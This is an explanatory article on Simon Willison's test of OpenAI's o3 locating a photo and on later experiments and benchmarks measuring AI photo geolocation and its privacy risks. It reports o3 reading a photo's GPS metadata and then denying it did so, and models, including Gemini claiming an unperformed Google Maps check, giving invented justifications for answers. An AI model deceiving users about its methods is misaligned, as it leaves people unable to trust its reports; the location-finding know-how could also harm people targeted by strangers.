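# Simon Willison on o3's photo geolocation and what it means for privacy

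## What did Willison do, and what did he conclude?

Photo geolocation means using what a photograph shows, such as plants, road markings, roof shapes or a sign in a window, to work out where it was taken. Hobbyists and investigators have long done this by eye, and in April 2025 many people noticed that ChatGPT could do it too. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, published on 26 April, Willison (2025) described giving OpenAI's o3 model one of his own photos and following its attempt to locate it.

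Simon Willison is an independent open-source developer who co-created the web framework Django and has blogged since 2002. He coined the term "prompt injection" for a class of attacks on systems built on language models. He takes no payment for covering particular topics, but AI companies, including OpenAI, often invite him to preview their products.

### The pieces involved

GeoGuessr, an online game from 2013, turned this skill into a competition. Players see a Google Street View scene and mark on a map where they think it is, earning more points the closer they get. Serious players memorise what utility poles and licence plates look like in different countries.

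A photo can also reveal where it was taken through its EXIF metadata, which phones and cameras write into the image file and which can include GPS coordinates. In December 2012, Vice magazine published a photo of the businessman John McAfee, who was then on the run. The coordinates in the file placed him in Guatemala, and the authorities there caught him two days later. Taking a screenshot of a photo is a common way to remove the metadata, but any visual clues to the location remain.

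o3, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 16 April 2025, was a vision-language model, meaning an AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. It was also a reasoning model, so it wrote out a long stretch of working, called the reasoning trace, before answering. ChatGPT showed users a version of that text. o3 could also use tools, running code or searching the web while answering. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how o3 and the smaller o4-mini combined these abilities to crop, zoom and rotate an uploaded picture while reasoning, then continue from the result. The method scored 95.7 per cent on V*, a test of visual search. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT.

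### The El Granada photo

Willison took his test photo from an outside table at a bar near his home in El Granada, a tiny town on the California coast just north of Half Moon Bay. He thought it was a solid challenge because it had so few distinctive features. It shows a cream-coloured house with a grey roof behind a white picket fence, with two white vehicles nearby and a person in red standing between them. Orange flowers and a fire table are in the foreground, and hills under an overcast sky are in the background.

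Willison switched off ChatGPT's memory features because he had found that o3 used his earlier conversations as a hint. He then uploaded the photo with the one-line prompt "Guess where this photo was taken", leaving the EXIF metadata in the file. When readers objected on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in the thread *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and entertaining* (2025), he replied that earlier trials had convinced him o3 was not using the metadata.

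o3 began with a mistake. The opening of its trace was a statement that it could not see images and would have to rely on metadata, along with a resolution of 1024 by 768. Directly afterwards came a description of the very picture it supposedly could not see, complete with picket fence, fire pit, olive trees and California poppies. On the strength of that first look o3 suggested the central coast of California, "like Cambria or Morro Bay".

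Next, o3 looked for a licence plate to confirm the state. It ran a few lines of Python to get the image's size, which was 3,456 by 4,608 pixels, very different from the earlier figure. It then cropped a 900-by-800-pixel rectangle around the vehicle, less than a twentieth of the picture. From the enlarged crop, o3 reported the standard California design, a white background with red characters. (California's standard plates have blue characters, with the state's name in red above them.) It proposed zooming in further to check.

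For another six minutes, o3 kept cropping the photo, commenting on each new view and comparing it with what it had noted before. Willison reported 25 crops, and ChatGPT listed the thinking time as 6 minutes 48 seconds. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (Willison, 2025), published on the day of release, had quoted OpenAI's claim that answers came "typically in under a minute". Readers could not check most of the crops because ChatGPT's sharing feature left most of the code out of the transcript Willison published.

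The final answer opened with a table of clues, which in substance ran like this:

| What o3 picked out | What o3 took it to suggest |
|---|---|
| A California-style plate on the SUV | Almost certainly California |
| Poppies in bloom, an olive tree, a cool grey sky | Plants and weather of the central coast |
| Low pastel cottages, picket fences, a rope-and-post rail | The beach towns between Santa Cruz and Pismo |
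| Green hills right behind the town, no high peaks or snow | The Santa Lucia or Santa Cruz coastal hills |

Most of this was already in the description that o3 wrote before it cropped anything, and so was its first guess. o3 guessed that Willison had taken the picture from a café patio in Cambria's West Village, a block or two from Moonstone Beach Drive. That was about 200 miles off. But at the end of its answer, o3 added in brackets that if Cambria was wrong, its next guess would be Half Moon Bay–El Granada, which was correct.

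The result would be more useful for finding Willison than for playing GeoGuessr. A GeoGuessr player gets one guess, and o3's would have been Cambria, which was wrong. Someone trying to find Willison would have had two short stretches of a very long coast to search, one of them containing the bar. The fallback guess needs the most caution, because Willison later corrected his post to say that ChatGPT had been giving o3 his approximate location all along.

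Willison also briefly tested other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had impressed him in similar trials, although neither could zoom in on a photo. He linked to an answer in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified "a small to mid-sized California coastal town", which is correct but too vague to locate El Granada. Google's Gemini app included the words "Given that my current location context is El Granada, California" in its answer, which Willison called cheating. He then sent the request to Gemini 2.5 Pro through its API, the interface meant for programmers, and it confidently named the patio of a particular restaurant in Cayucos. That was also wrong, and close to o3's first guess of Cambria, just up the coast. o3 did better because it offered a second guess.

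A Hacker News commenter, thegeomaster, tried the photo on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without o3's long reasoning phase. GPT-4o's first guess was Carmel-by-the-Sea, about 100 miles off by the commenter's estimate, and its second was Half Moon Bay. Its first guess was closer than o3's. One run of each model is very weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Willison's own doubt that o3 needed to crop the photo so many times. He suspected that o3 took in images at low resolution, so a closer crop of a licence plate would help, but 25 crops of one photo still struck him as "a little performative". At launch, OpenAI had listed redundant image manipulation among the method's limitations. Willison considered o3's use of tools during its reasoning to be new, and Willison (2025), in *AI assisted search-based research actually works now*, had praised the same feature for web search five days earlier.

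### His conclusions

Willison began his conclusions by saying that watching o3 pan, zoom and try out theories was "wildly entertaining", like living in an episode of the television series *CSI*.

Willison also called o3's photo geolocation "deeply dystopian". He wrote that technology could now identify locations from photographs and that people needed to understand how easy this had become. He warned anyone with a reason to worry about their safety that any photo they shared, even one as bland as his, could reveal where they were.

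Willison said "could", so he was claiming only a possibility, and a few successes are enough to establish that, even if his main example was placed correctly only on the second attempt. His warning is forceful because the picture was dull and locating it took little effort. A cautious person who avoids posting street signs and landmarks might well have thought this photo harmless. Placing it took a $20-a-month subscription and a six-word prompt, and the person typing didn't need to know anything about Californian plants or architecture.

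Finally, Willison noted that almost anyone could use the technology, which he thought had both negative and positive implications. The benefit, as with AI image generation, was that people could try it themselves and get "a visceral lesson in what's now possible".

Willison's evidence is one photograph described in detail and some informal trials, including tests of two older pictures, from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, that he added in the update about his location. He did not measure accuracy. He also proposed no policy, made no demands of OpenAI, lawmakers or the sites where people post their pictures, and gave no advice on how to make a photo safer to share.

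When a commenter pressed him on the metadata, Willison answered that he did not feel a need to be "100% robust". He said his key message was that "it's really weird and entertaining to watch it do this", and that o3 seemed quite good at it. Elsewhere in the Hacker News thread he gave the key message as "try it out and see for yourself", and he did not mention privacy in either version. He was firmer that these models can guess locations, saying he would stake his credibility on it, and then offered "trust me, bro" as an alternative wording.

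### Where the post falls in April 2025

The models' ability to geolocate photos was already known by 26 April. Willison's release-day note covered tools, prices and the models' drawings of pelicans on bicycles, but not geolocation. Other users noticed the ability within hours of the release. On the afternoon of 17 April, *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (Hawkins, 2025) reported a viral trend of people on X giving the new models photos of restaurant menus, neighbourhood streets and selfies from outside bars. Hawkins also raised the worry that anyone could upload a stranger's Instagram picture and ask where it was taken.

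On 18 April, the photography site PetaPixel followed with a small test of its own in *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025). Its staff gave ChatGPT eight of their pictures and scored five as correct. The scoring was loose, as the five appear to include a garden in Athens that ChatGPT placed a mile from the true spot, while a courtyard in Prague counted as a miss although the guess was only a 12-minute walk away. The pictures varied a great deal in difficulty. A college hockey photo showed one team's name on the goalkeeper's jersey and a sign for Bangor's airport behind the glass, but a photo of an English cemetery showed little beyond gravestones and a red-brick building. ChatGPT leaned towards the north of England for the cemetery, which was in Birmingham. PetaPixel warned that ChatGPT could sound nearly certain when it was wrong.

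By the following week, PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media* (2025) called the trend a potential "doxxing and privacy nightmare" and included a reply from OpenAI about its safeguards. Doxxing is publishing someone's private details without consent. So when Willison wrote, the press had already been covering the capability for over a week and had warned about its risks. He added a detailed account of a single case in which the true location was known, and showed o3's trace.

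Willison returned to the subject in three short entries over the next two days, which his tag page *4 posts tagged “geoguessing”* (2025) lists alongside the main post. In the first, later on 26 April, Willison (2025) passed on remarks by SamPatt, a competitive GeoGuessr player, about how much the best players infer from signs of Street View's equipment. They recognise the generation of the camera, and they know that a second car follows Google's in Nigeria and Tunisia and that bad stitching leaves rifts in the sky over Senegal, Montenegro and Albania. A holiday snapshot has no such clues, so skill at the game only partly overlaps with skill at locating ordinary photos.

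That evening Willison (2025) quoted Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat, who had seen language models improve dramatically at the task since 2023. On 28 April Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, linked to an experiment by Sam Patterson (SamPatt). Patterson had played five rounds against o3 and narrowly lost. He had also put false GPS coordinates in image files to test whether they would mislead o3. Willison called the experiment "much more thorough" than his own attempt.

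## Did o3 work out the location from the picture?

Patterson put false coordinates in his files because many readers suspected that o3 had the location before it examined the scene. A model in ChatGPT receives other information along with the picture, and several pieces of it can reveal a location.

### Answers from outside the scene

The most direct way for o3 to get a location without working it out from the picture is to read the photo's EXIF metadata. In the Hacker News thread *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and entertaining*, the cryptographer Matthew Green said o3 reasoned for three minutes and "absolutely nailed" the location of his photo from the plants, the colour of a fence and a comparison with nearby pictures. Green added that he had accidentally left the exact coordinates in the file. Patterson tried to find the same view in Street View, gave o3 a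 screenshot, and judged from the reply that o3 probably hadn't needed the coordinates.

A commenter called vessenes had firmer evidence. He wrote that o3 "definitely cheats when it can" and linked to a chat in which it had extracted the photo's metadata and "wasn't ashamed" when he complained. Willison added the case to his post, saying that o3 had lied about using the metadata even though the trace showed it doing so. Another reader noticed that o3 had attributed its guess in the chat partly to the angle of the light, which supposedly matched mid-February at about 47 degrees north. That reader thought o3 had taken both the date and the latitude from the file.

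Deleting only the coordinates may not be enough. The commenter martinald deleted them but left the time in, and o3 wrote a Python program to read the time-zone offset and narrow down the location.

File names can also reveal a photo's location. The year before, Patterson had helped build a geolocation benchmark during an AI safety fellowship. Even poor open-source models were identifying difficult places from small images. The team then realised that its software was putting the location in each file's name.

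ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations is harder to notice. One user uploaded the same photo of a river with memory off and then on. With memory off, the answer was somewhere in New England or the Mid-Atlantic, with four possible rivers. With memory on, it was the Merrimack or the Concord, in Massachusetts or southern New Hampshire. The photo was taken in southern New Hampshire. ChatGPT can also give the model the user's approximate location. When Patterson asked how o3 had found the exact trailhead in one of his local photos, the reply mentioned that he lived nearby.

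These leaks affect Willison's warning in different ways. Chat memory and approximate location describe the person asking, so they would rarely help a stranger locate someone else's holiday photo, and a test that allows them exaggerates the danger. EXIF metadata helps the stranger only if it is still in the file. Web search is available to everyone, so although a model that reads a shop's name and looks up the address is breaking GeoGuessr's rules, a stranger could still find the shop's owner that way.

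### Willison's correction

Willison originally argued that if o3 had read the coordinates, its first guess would have been El Granada, not Cambria. One sceptic replied that a good cheat might offer a slightly wrong place as cover. The reported cases don't look like that, because o3 read the metadata, gave the matching answer and supplied visual reasons for it. Willison had also repeated the experiment with a screenshot and wrote that it worked the same way. His argument holds up fairly well on the narrow question of whether o3 used the EXIF data.

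ChatGPT was giving o3 an approximate location, Half Moon Bay, presumably to improve its searches. Willison was "embarrassed" that he hadn't thought to check for this. o3 could have used this hint and still preferred Cambria because of how the cottages looked. The hint could also explain its fallback guess, Half Moon Bay–El Granada. Willison told readers that the hint never came up in the trace he could see, but that o3 might well have used it.

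In the thread, thegeomaster, who lives in a small European country, reported trying the photo on GPT-4o, whose second guess was also Half Moon Bay. Unless something else pointed ChatGPT towards California, the older model got that guess from the scene alone. This makes it slightly more plausible that o3's second guess also came from the photo, but doesn't prove it.

Willison then tried two photos he had taken thousands of miles from home, one in rural Madagascar and one in urban Buenos Aires. He used screenshots to remove the metadata, so o3 could not rely on that or on his own location. He reported "convincing answers for both" but gave no distances. When a reader objected that both pictures showed iconic landmarks, he replied that he wasn't sure how iconic the rocky outcrop in Madagascar was, since Google returned little about it. These two tests avoid the location leak that undermined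 the El Granada result, but they are too few and too loosely scored to show how well o3 can locate an ordinary scene.

### Patterson's match

Patterson played five Street View rounds of GeoGuessr against o3, giving it screenshots. His rating of 1,188 put him in the Master I division, just below the top one. o3 won by 23,179 points to 22,054, out of a possible 25,000. Willison noted that o3 was closer in only two rounds but gained enough in those to win. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, o3 got all five countries right, and two of its guesses were within a few hundred metres of the right spot. Patterson wrote in his closing summary that most of his own guesses took under two minutes, while o3's often took more than four.

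o3 had web access and used it in two rounds, which GeoGuessr's rules forbid. In Austria it read a taxi firm's web address from the rear window of a car, looked the firm up and found that it was based in Dornbirn. In Ireland, its search terms suggested that it had already recognised the road. After readers complained, Patterson reran both rounds without search, and the guesses came out nearly identical.

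In the test with false coordinates, Patterson reminded o3 that it could use Python to read the EXIF tags. The model found coordinates in suburban Bangkok and rejected them because the photo showed what it called an "Andean coffee-zone scene". Patterson wrote that the model "ignored the spoof", but it had compared the coordinates with the picture, and it could reject them only if it already had a fair idea of the location. True coordinates would not have conflicted with the picture, so the result is compatible with what vessenes saw. The test also doesn't show what o3 would do with false coordinates a hundred miles away in a similar landscape.

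Street View pictures can themselves reveal where they were taken, through the camera quirks that Willison had quoted Patterson describing. India, for example, is often recognisable from the image quality alone. Patterson's images were also fairly easy to place. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had no training in the game, reported that he could often get within 10 to 50 miles on them. About half the pictures contained a sign with a place name, including one welcoming visitors to Puerto Parra. Reading a sign still counts as working from the picture, but it doesn't show how well o3 can locate a photo without signs.

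### Alexander's rocks, grass and brown water

The journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that o3 named the exact beach in her photo, Marina State Beach in Monterey, and commenters had attributed this to metadata, memory or her internet address. Alexander wanted pictures with almost nothing in them. He took the first from Street View and the other four from old personal photos that weren't online. Only one came from within a thousand miles of where he was. He took screenshots, pasted them into Microsoft Paint and saved them again to clear the metadata. He also mirrored every picture to make it harder to match against Street View.

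Alexander used a prompt of Piper's, many hundreds of words long, that told o3 not to look at metadata or reason from the user's IP address. It required o3 to name five candidate regions, with the first and fifth at least 160 km apart, and to try to disprove its favourite. It allowed web searches. Alexander added a sixth picture, of a whole house, at the end.

| Picture | o3's first answer | True location |
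|---|---|---|
| A featureless plain | The Llano Estacado, on the Texas–New Mexico border | In that region, about 110 miles from the exact point o3 gave when pressed |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km | Kala Pattar, a few miles north of Gorak Shep |
| A student's dorm room | Ohio State University, offered as a typical example | Sonoma State University, California |
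| A close-up of a lawn | The Pacific Northwest | Westland, Michigan |
| A patch of brown river | The Ganges near Varanasi | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand |
| A suburban house | Richfield, Minnesota | Westland, Michigan |

o3's misses also suggest that it worked from the picture. If it had been getting the location from the file or the account, that should have helped as much with the dorm room and the lawn as with the rocks. But o3 did badly on pictures with little regional information and did best on two outdoor landscapes. It ranked the Mekong fourth for the brown water because it reasoned that upstream dams had recently made the river bluer. When Alexander told it that the photo dated from 2008, it moved the Mekong to first place, although it then chose a stretch far downstream near Phnom Penh.

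The house fits less well, because its photo had many more clues than the photo of the plain, yet o3 gave Michigan and Ontario together only about a 10 per cent chance. Alexander looked up the Minnesota street and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood, so the error may be due more to how alike Midwestern suburbs look than to a weakness in o3.

Nepal is the most impressive result in the set, but o3 may favour places that many people photograph, and Gorak Shep is on the trekking route to Everest. A reader had proposed this theory, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, Alexander thought it fitted another of his own mountain pictures, for which the correct answer, Mount Olympus, was only o3's third guess. Guessing famous mountains would work well for Alexander's rocks and badly for an obscure peak. But o3 would still need something in the picture to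 suggest high mountains, and it had little else to use because the rocks were mirrored and came from an unpublished photo.

Alexander's results and the rejected Bangkok coordinates together make it very likely that o3 could often work out where a photo was taken from the picture. We can't tell whether it did so for the El Granada photo, because it also had access to Willison's approximate location.

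### What cropping and searching added

If Willison was right that o3 took in pictures at low resolution, cropping would have helped it make out small details. A vision-language model converts an image into a limited amount of numerical data, and developers commonly shrink large images first. This can make a licence plate in the background unreadable. If the model crops the area around the plate and submits that as a new image, the crop needs little or no shrinking and the characters stay readable.

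The resolution of 1024 by 768 at the start of Willison's trace may not have been a mistake. Turned on its side, it has exactly the photo's proportions, so it could be the size of the reduced copy o3 received. It is also a very common screen size, so the match could be a coincidence. A copy that small would keep about one in twenty of the photo's pixels, whereas the 900-by-800 crop around the vehicle would fit at almost full resolution.

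Later research makes the hypothesis more plausible. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Georgia Tech researchers working with top GeoGuessr players, compared the players' explanations with those of models that had no tools. The players used distant snow poles, faint dashes at the edge of a road and the striped ends of a bridge. The models mostly cited things that filled a large part of the frame, and the researchers suspected that shrinking the image had erased the smaller details.

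It is unclear whether the 25 crops helped o3. OpenAI reported that working on images during reasoning significantly improved results on every perception benchmark it tried, even without web browsing, but none of those it named tested geolocation. It also warned that o3 could misread the image even after choosing the right crop, and could reach different answers on different attempts. Patterson saw "a lot of unnecessary and repetitive cropping" and said that advertising distracted o3 several times.

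Users who compared o3 with GPT-4o disagreed. One, thegeomaster, thought GPT-4o usually had the right idea at once and o3's tools merely confirmed it and narrowed it a little. When GPT-4o had no clue, thegeomaster wrote, o3 "just spins in circles". Another, wongarsu, found the two mostly comparable, but for one photo GPT-4o could only list three plausible countries, while o3 came within about 500 metres. The models differ in more than their tools, so neither account isolates the effect of zooming. Patterson's rerun without search comes closer because he changed only the tool and kept the same model, but it covers just two rounds.

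In a larger experiment, *GeoVista*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce o3's behaviour in an open-source model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it one tool to crop and enlarge part of an image and another to search the web. At each step the model wrote out its reasoning, called a tool and received the result, repeating this until it was ready to answer. The researchers first trained the model on 2,000 worked examples of this process. They then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 images, with a reward of 1 for the right country, 2 for the right state or province and 4 for the right city.

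The test set had 512 photos, 512 street panoramas and 108 satellite images. It excluded famous landmarks and scenes that gave no clue to their location. Before training, the model named the right city for 33 per cent of the images. After training, it did so for 73 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training also cut the model's median error from 2,210 km to 2.35 km.

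The tools alone can't explain that improvement. Wang and colleagues gave the same two tools to the untrained model and to three other open-source models built to reason with images, and none of the four got more than a third of the cities right. When they skipped the worked examples, the model tended not to call its tools and its median error was 55 km. Without reinforcement learning, the error was 11 km. Wang and colleagues credit much of the success to web search, but they never switched off search or zoom in the finished model, so some of the gain could have come from practice at locating 12,000 images.

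Willison's prediction that other vendors would soon build tools into their models' reasoning came true within seven months. In November 2025, Wang and colleagues listed Google's Gemini 2.5 models and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 in GeoVista among the commercial systems that made repeated tool calls while they reasoned. They also named several open projects inspired by o3, including Thyme and Mini-o3.

### Are the listed clues the real reasons?

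o3's lists of clues are persuasive, and that is a reason for caution. Alexander thought that the model had jumped to the Llano Estacado too quickly, on evidence that would have fitted many other plains. For Piper's beach it cited tan sand, medium surf and grey winter skies, which hardly single out one beach in California. Willison's trace, too, had named Cambria before the first crop.

When someone in the Hacker News discussion asked whether to trust a model's account of how it found an answer, Willison replied "Not at all." He explained that the model can't look back at what happened inside it, so it produces a convincing rationale for what it has already said. Another commenter objected that reasoning models do all their thinking in writing, but a model can do some of the work without writing it down, and ChatGPT shows only a version of the trace. For example, after o3 correctly guessed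 the location of one user's photo of a Bangkok street, its explanation was that people were wearing yellow to honour the monarchy. The explanation didn't mention a small Thai flag in the picture. Code in the trace is better evidence, since it records what the program ran. The trace exposed the metadata in vessenes's case.

To measure the problem, GeoRC collected 800 explanations for 500 Street View scenes from three leading players, including the 2025 world champion Radu Casapu. A language model then compared other explanations with theirs, measuring the share of each explanation's points that matched the expert's and the share of the expert's points that it covered. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

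The experts averaged about 57 when scored against one another, because there are many good reasons for the same guess. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the models, with 44. As a baseline, the researchers gave a language model the country and city but no picture, and its invented explanations scored 18. Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, scored 24 but named the right country for 58 per cent of the scenes, so it was getting information from the pictures that its explanations barely reflected. Among the larger models, too, better guesses didn't always come with better explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91 per cent of countries right and GPT-4.1 got 78 per cent, but their explanations scored almost the same.

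Talreja and colleagues found that in the weaker explanations, the models tended to start from a conclusion and justify it afterwards. For a scene in Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to make out blurry Cyrillic letters on a bus stop, named a nearby town and said that a search on Google Maps, which it could not access, had confirmed the exact location. Piper's prompt had warned o3 against the same habit, saying that it tended to imagine it had checked satellite images.

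GeoRC didn't include o3, and its scoring is rough, with automatic scores differing from the human graders' by about 12 points on average. More basically, it only measures agreement with experts. A model could recite an expert's clues without using them, or get the answer from a real pattern in the soil that no player would think to mention. To find out which clues matter, someone has to change them and see whether the guess changes, as Patterson did with the coordinates. Painting out the poppies in Willison's photo would be a similar test.

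Talreja and colleagues hope that better explanations will help people protect themselves by obscuring whatever reveals a photo's location. With current explanations, a person could cover every clue listed and still miss the one the model used.

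## How accurate is AI photo geolocation now?

Willison, Patterson and Alexander tried o3 on fewer than twenty photos between them, too few to show how often it succeeds or how accurate its guesses are. Later testers have used from ten photos to several thousand. By autumn 2026, the best models could place roughly a quarter of outdoor photos within a kilometre of where they were taken, and about half within a few tens of kilometres, without looking anything up. Models that can search the web may do much better, but there is little evidence for that.

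### Measuring a miss

Most testers measure how far each guess is from the true location, then report the median error. Half of the guesses are closer than this distance. The median is more useful than the average because one guess on the wrong continent can add thousands of kilometres to the total.

Testers also count the guesses that fall within a set distance. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford paper on a system built for geolocation, describes 1 km as roughly street-level accuracy and 25 km as city-level. A street-level guess by this measure can still be too imprecise for finding a house, because a circle with a radius of 1 km covers about three square kilometres, which in a city can include thousands of homes.

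Some testers use GeoGuessr's points instead. Haas and colleagues recorded results from the game and estimated that its score on the world map is about 5000 × e^(−d/1492.7), where d is the error in kilometres. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score halves for roughly every 1,035 km of error.

o3's first guess for Willison's photo, Cambria, was 200 miles off, or about 322 km. It would have earned about 4,030 points, four-fifths of the maximum. A guess 5 km off earns about 4,983 and a guess 500 metres off about 4,998. Only 15 points separate the wrong end of town from a few streets away, although that difference matters most to someone trying to find a home. The formula mainly rewards avoiding huge mistakes, which is how o3 could beat Patterson while being closer in only two of their five rounds.

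Investigators at Bellingcat ran into the same problem. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) added a second score, from 0 to 100, on a logarithmic scale. Cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres improves that score as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

### o3 and its successors

The blogger Sean Goedecke tested the long prompt that Piper had written and Alexander had borrowed in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (May 2026). After each mistake, Piper had asked o3 how it could have avoided the error and added the answer to the prompt. Goedecke collected 200 images from Wikimedia Commons, the nature site iNaturalist, and Geograph, an archive of photos of Britain and Ireland. Most showed roads and landscapes, and twelve were indoor scenes. He checked that the files had no EXIF metadata and ran o3 on all of them twice.

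o3's median error was 83 km with a plain prompt and 102 km with the long one. That gap may be chance, because the two prompts produced almost the same number of guesses within 25 km (58 and 59). But o3's ability clearly didn't come from the long prompt. Goedecke's explanation is that people give elaborate instructions to a model that is already good at a task, then credit the instructions when it does well. The test took him about six hours and cost $15.

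He also ran two of OpenAI's later models with the plain prompt. GPT-5.4 had a median error of 163 km and GPT-5.5 had a median error of 157 km, both nearly twice o3's. GPT-5.4 placed 26 images within 25 km of the correct location, and GPT-5.5 placed 39.

The top comment on Hacker News objected that the images were public, so the models might already have learned them. Goedecke replied that the models would have done better if they had learned the images together with their locations, and that the images would still be useful for comparing prompts and models. The comparison of the two prompts is sound because he ran both on the same model, but the comparison between models is weaker because they may have trained on different pictures. However, newer models have usually trained on more of the web, so any such advantage should have favoured GPT-5.5, which still did worse than o3.

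### How much depends on the photos

On other pictures, o3's errors have been both far smaller and far larger than 83 km. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, without metadata or outside tools, on IMAGEO-Bench, its new set of three photo collections. The table combines the paper's results for o3 with Goedecke's.

| Photos | Number | o3's median error |
|---|---|---|
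| Private photos, never published (Li and colleagues) | 220 | 0.9 km |
| Street scenes from 123 countries (Li and colleagues) | 6,152 | 8.2 km |
| Roads and landscapes from public archives (Goedecke, plain prompt) | 200 | 83 km |
| Places in the United States listed on Google Maps (Li and colleagues) | 2,929 | 214 km |

The same model's error varied more than two-hundredfold between photo sets. Google Maps users had taken many of the photos in the hardest set inside restaurants, hotels and other businesses, where little of the surroundings was visible. The street scenes were easier partly because Li and colleagues had removed any without clear visual clues. The private photos were nearly all outdoor and mostly from towns and cities. Of the four sets, they most resemble what people post online, and o3 did best on them although it could not have seen them before. That makes the 83 km figure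 less reassuring, though the researchers' own snapshots may lean towards places that models are good at locating.

Accuracy also depends on where the photo was taken. On the street scenes, every model named the country reliably in the United States, Australia and western Europe, but accuracy fell in countries that are probably rarer in the training data. Within the United States, all the models did especially well in California and Florida. Li and colleagues suggest this is due to dense cities, distinctive landmarks and plentiful training data.

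Willison took his photo in California, so he may have tested o3 close to its best. But the state's high score could also come from a tendency to guess California whenever a photo shows sunshine and low houses. A model with that tendency would get many Californian photos right but misplace similar scenes from elsewhere, and counting correct answers by state doesn't reveal those misplaced guesses.

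In other ways, Willison's photo was hard. It had no readable street sign, so o3 had to rely mostly on plants and hills. Li and colleagues counted the words in o3's explanations and found that the most common ones concerned signs, streets, lanes and traffic lights, while words about plants, climate and terrain were much less common.

Li and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. o3's guesses were generally better when its ratings were higher, but it still gave a 4 or 5 when it placed Philadelphia's City Hall in Honolulu. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave a 4 or 5 when it mistook a bar on the Mexican coast for one in New York City.

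### Anthropic's 6,000 photos

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), a study of how models could help with surveillance and weapons work, includes a much larger test of recent models. The company took 6,000 photos with precise coordinates from a public Flickr collection, balanced them across the continents and removed those that were impossible to place, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no metadata and could not use search or other tools.

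| Model | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model | 385 km | 16.7% |

Progress looks different in the two columns. Mythos Preview's median error was about a fifth of Opus 5's, but its share of guesses within a kilometre was only about a third higher, so much of the improvement came from turning poor guesses into fair ones. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same median error, yet Kimi K3 got within a kilometre 1.7 times as often. For someone worried about a stranger finding their street, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, is much closer to Opus 5 than its median error suggests.

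Anthropic attributes the gap between Opus and the Mythos models to better vision and more knowledge of the world. For example, Mythos 5 correctly located a photo of the Stag's Head, a pub in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 focused on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5, after some confused reasoning, answered Melbourne.

These photos were public too, so Anthropic repeated the test with pictures from after the models' training cutoff. The results were similar, which makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers.

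In 2023, Haas and colleagues trained a specialised system on more than four million photos, mostly from Flickr, and tested it on two other sets of Flickr photos. Its median errors were 333 and 383 km, and it placed about 10 per cent of each set within a kilometre. Three years later Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, did about as well, and Mythos Preview had roughly a tenth of the error. Part of the gap comes from Anthropic's easier selection of photos, because the older test sets included the kind of impossible-to-locate pictures that Anthropic removed, such as a water bottle and a buoy in the open sea.

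### Are the models better than people?

Anthropic concluded from these results that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". For its human baseline, it used the median errors of GeoGuessr players that Haas and colleagues had recorded in 458 matches, rather than asking people to locate the 6,000 photos. Those medians were 151 km for the Champion Division (the top 0.01 per cent of players), 174 km for Master and 1,714 km for Gold.

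Anthropic acknowledges that the players had a different task. They could turn around and move along the road in Street View for more clues, while the models got one fixed picture, which gave the players an advantage. But the matches were timed, and each round was harder than the last. Haas and colleagues noticed the effect on their own system, whose error was higher in the matches than on randomly chosen Street View locations.

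Flickr photos may also be easier to place because photographers crowd into the same spots, so a model can learn what those places look like. Haas and colleagues checked how many test photos were taken within 100 metres of a picture in the Flickr collection they used for training. The share was 58 to 77 per cent in four older benchmarks, including both Flickr sets above, but only 8 per cent in a benchmark made from Street View.

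The claim that models beat the best players on this kind of photo is plausible but unproven until someone tests both on the same photos. Talreja and colleagues offer better support. They concluded that Gemini and GPT-5 rivalled their human experts at naming the location. But none of these figures compares models with investigators, who can spend days checking a roofline against satellite images, whereas even top players guess within minutes.

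### Bellingcat's three rounds

Bellingcat, which does that kind of work, has tested the models three times. In June 2025 it gave 20 models 25 of its staff's holiday photos, from every continent, and used Google Lens, a reverse image search, as the control. According to *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a post on the map blog The Map Room, a few ChatGPT models slightly outperformed Google Lens, and the rest did worse.

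The winner was o4-mini-high, a version of o4-mini that spends longer reasoning. O4-mini is a smaller model related to o3. Postma and Ramalho's 2026 article calls the winner "GPT 4o-mini", the name of a different, weaker OpenAI model. Bellingcat's own 2025 report calls it o4-mini-high, so the name in the later article is almost certainly a mistake.

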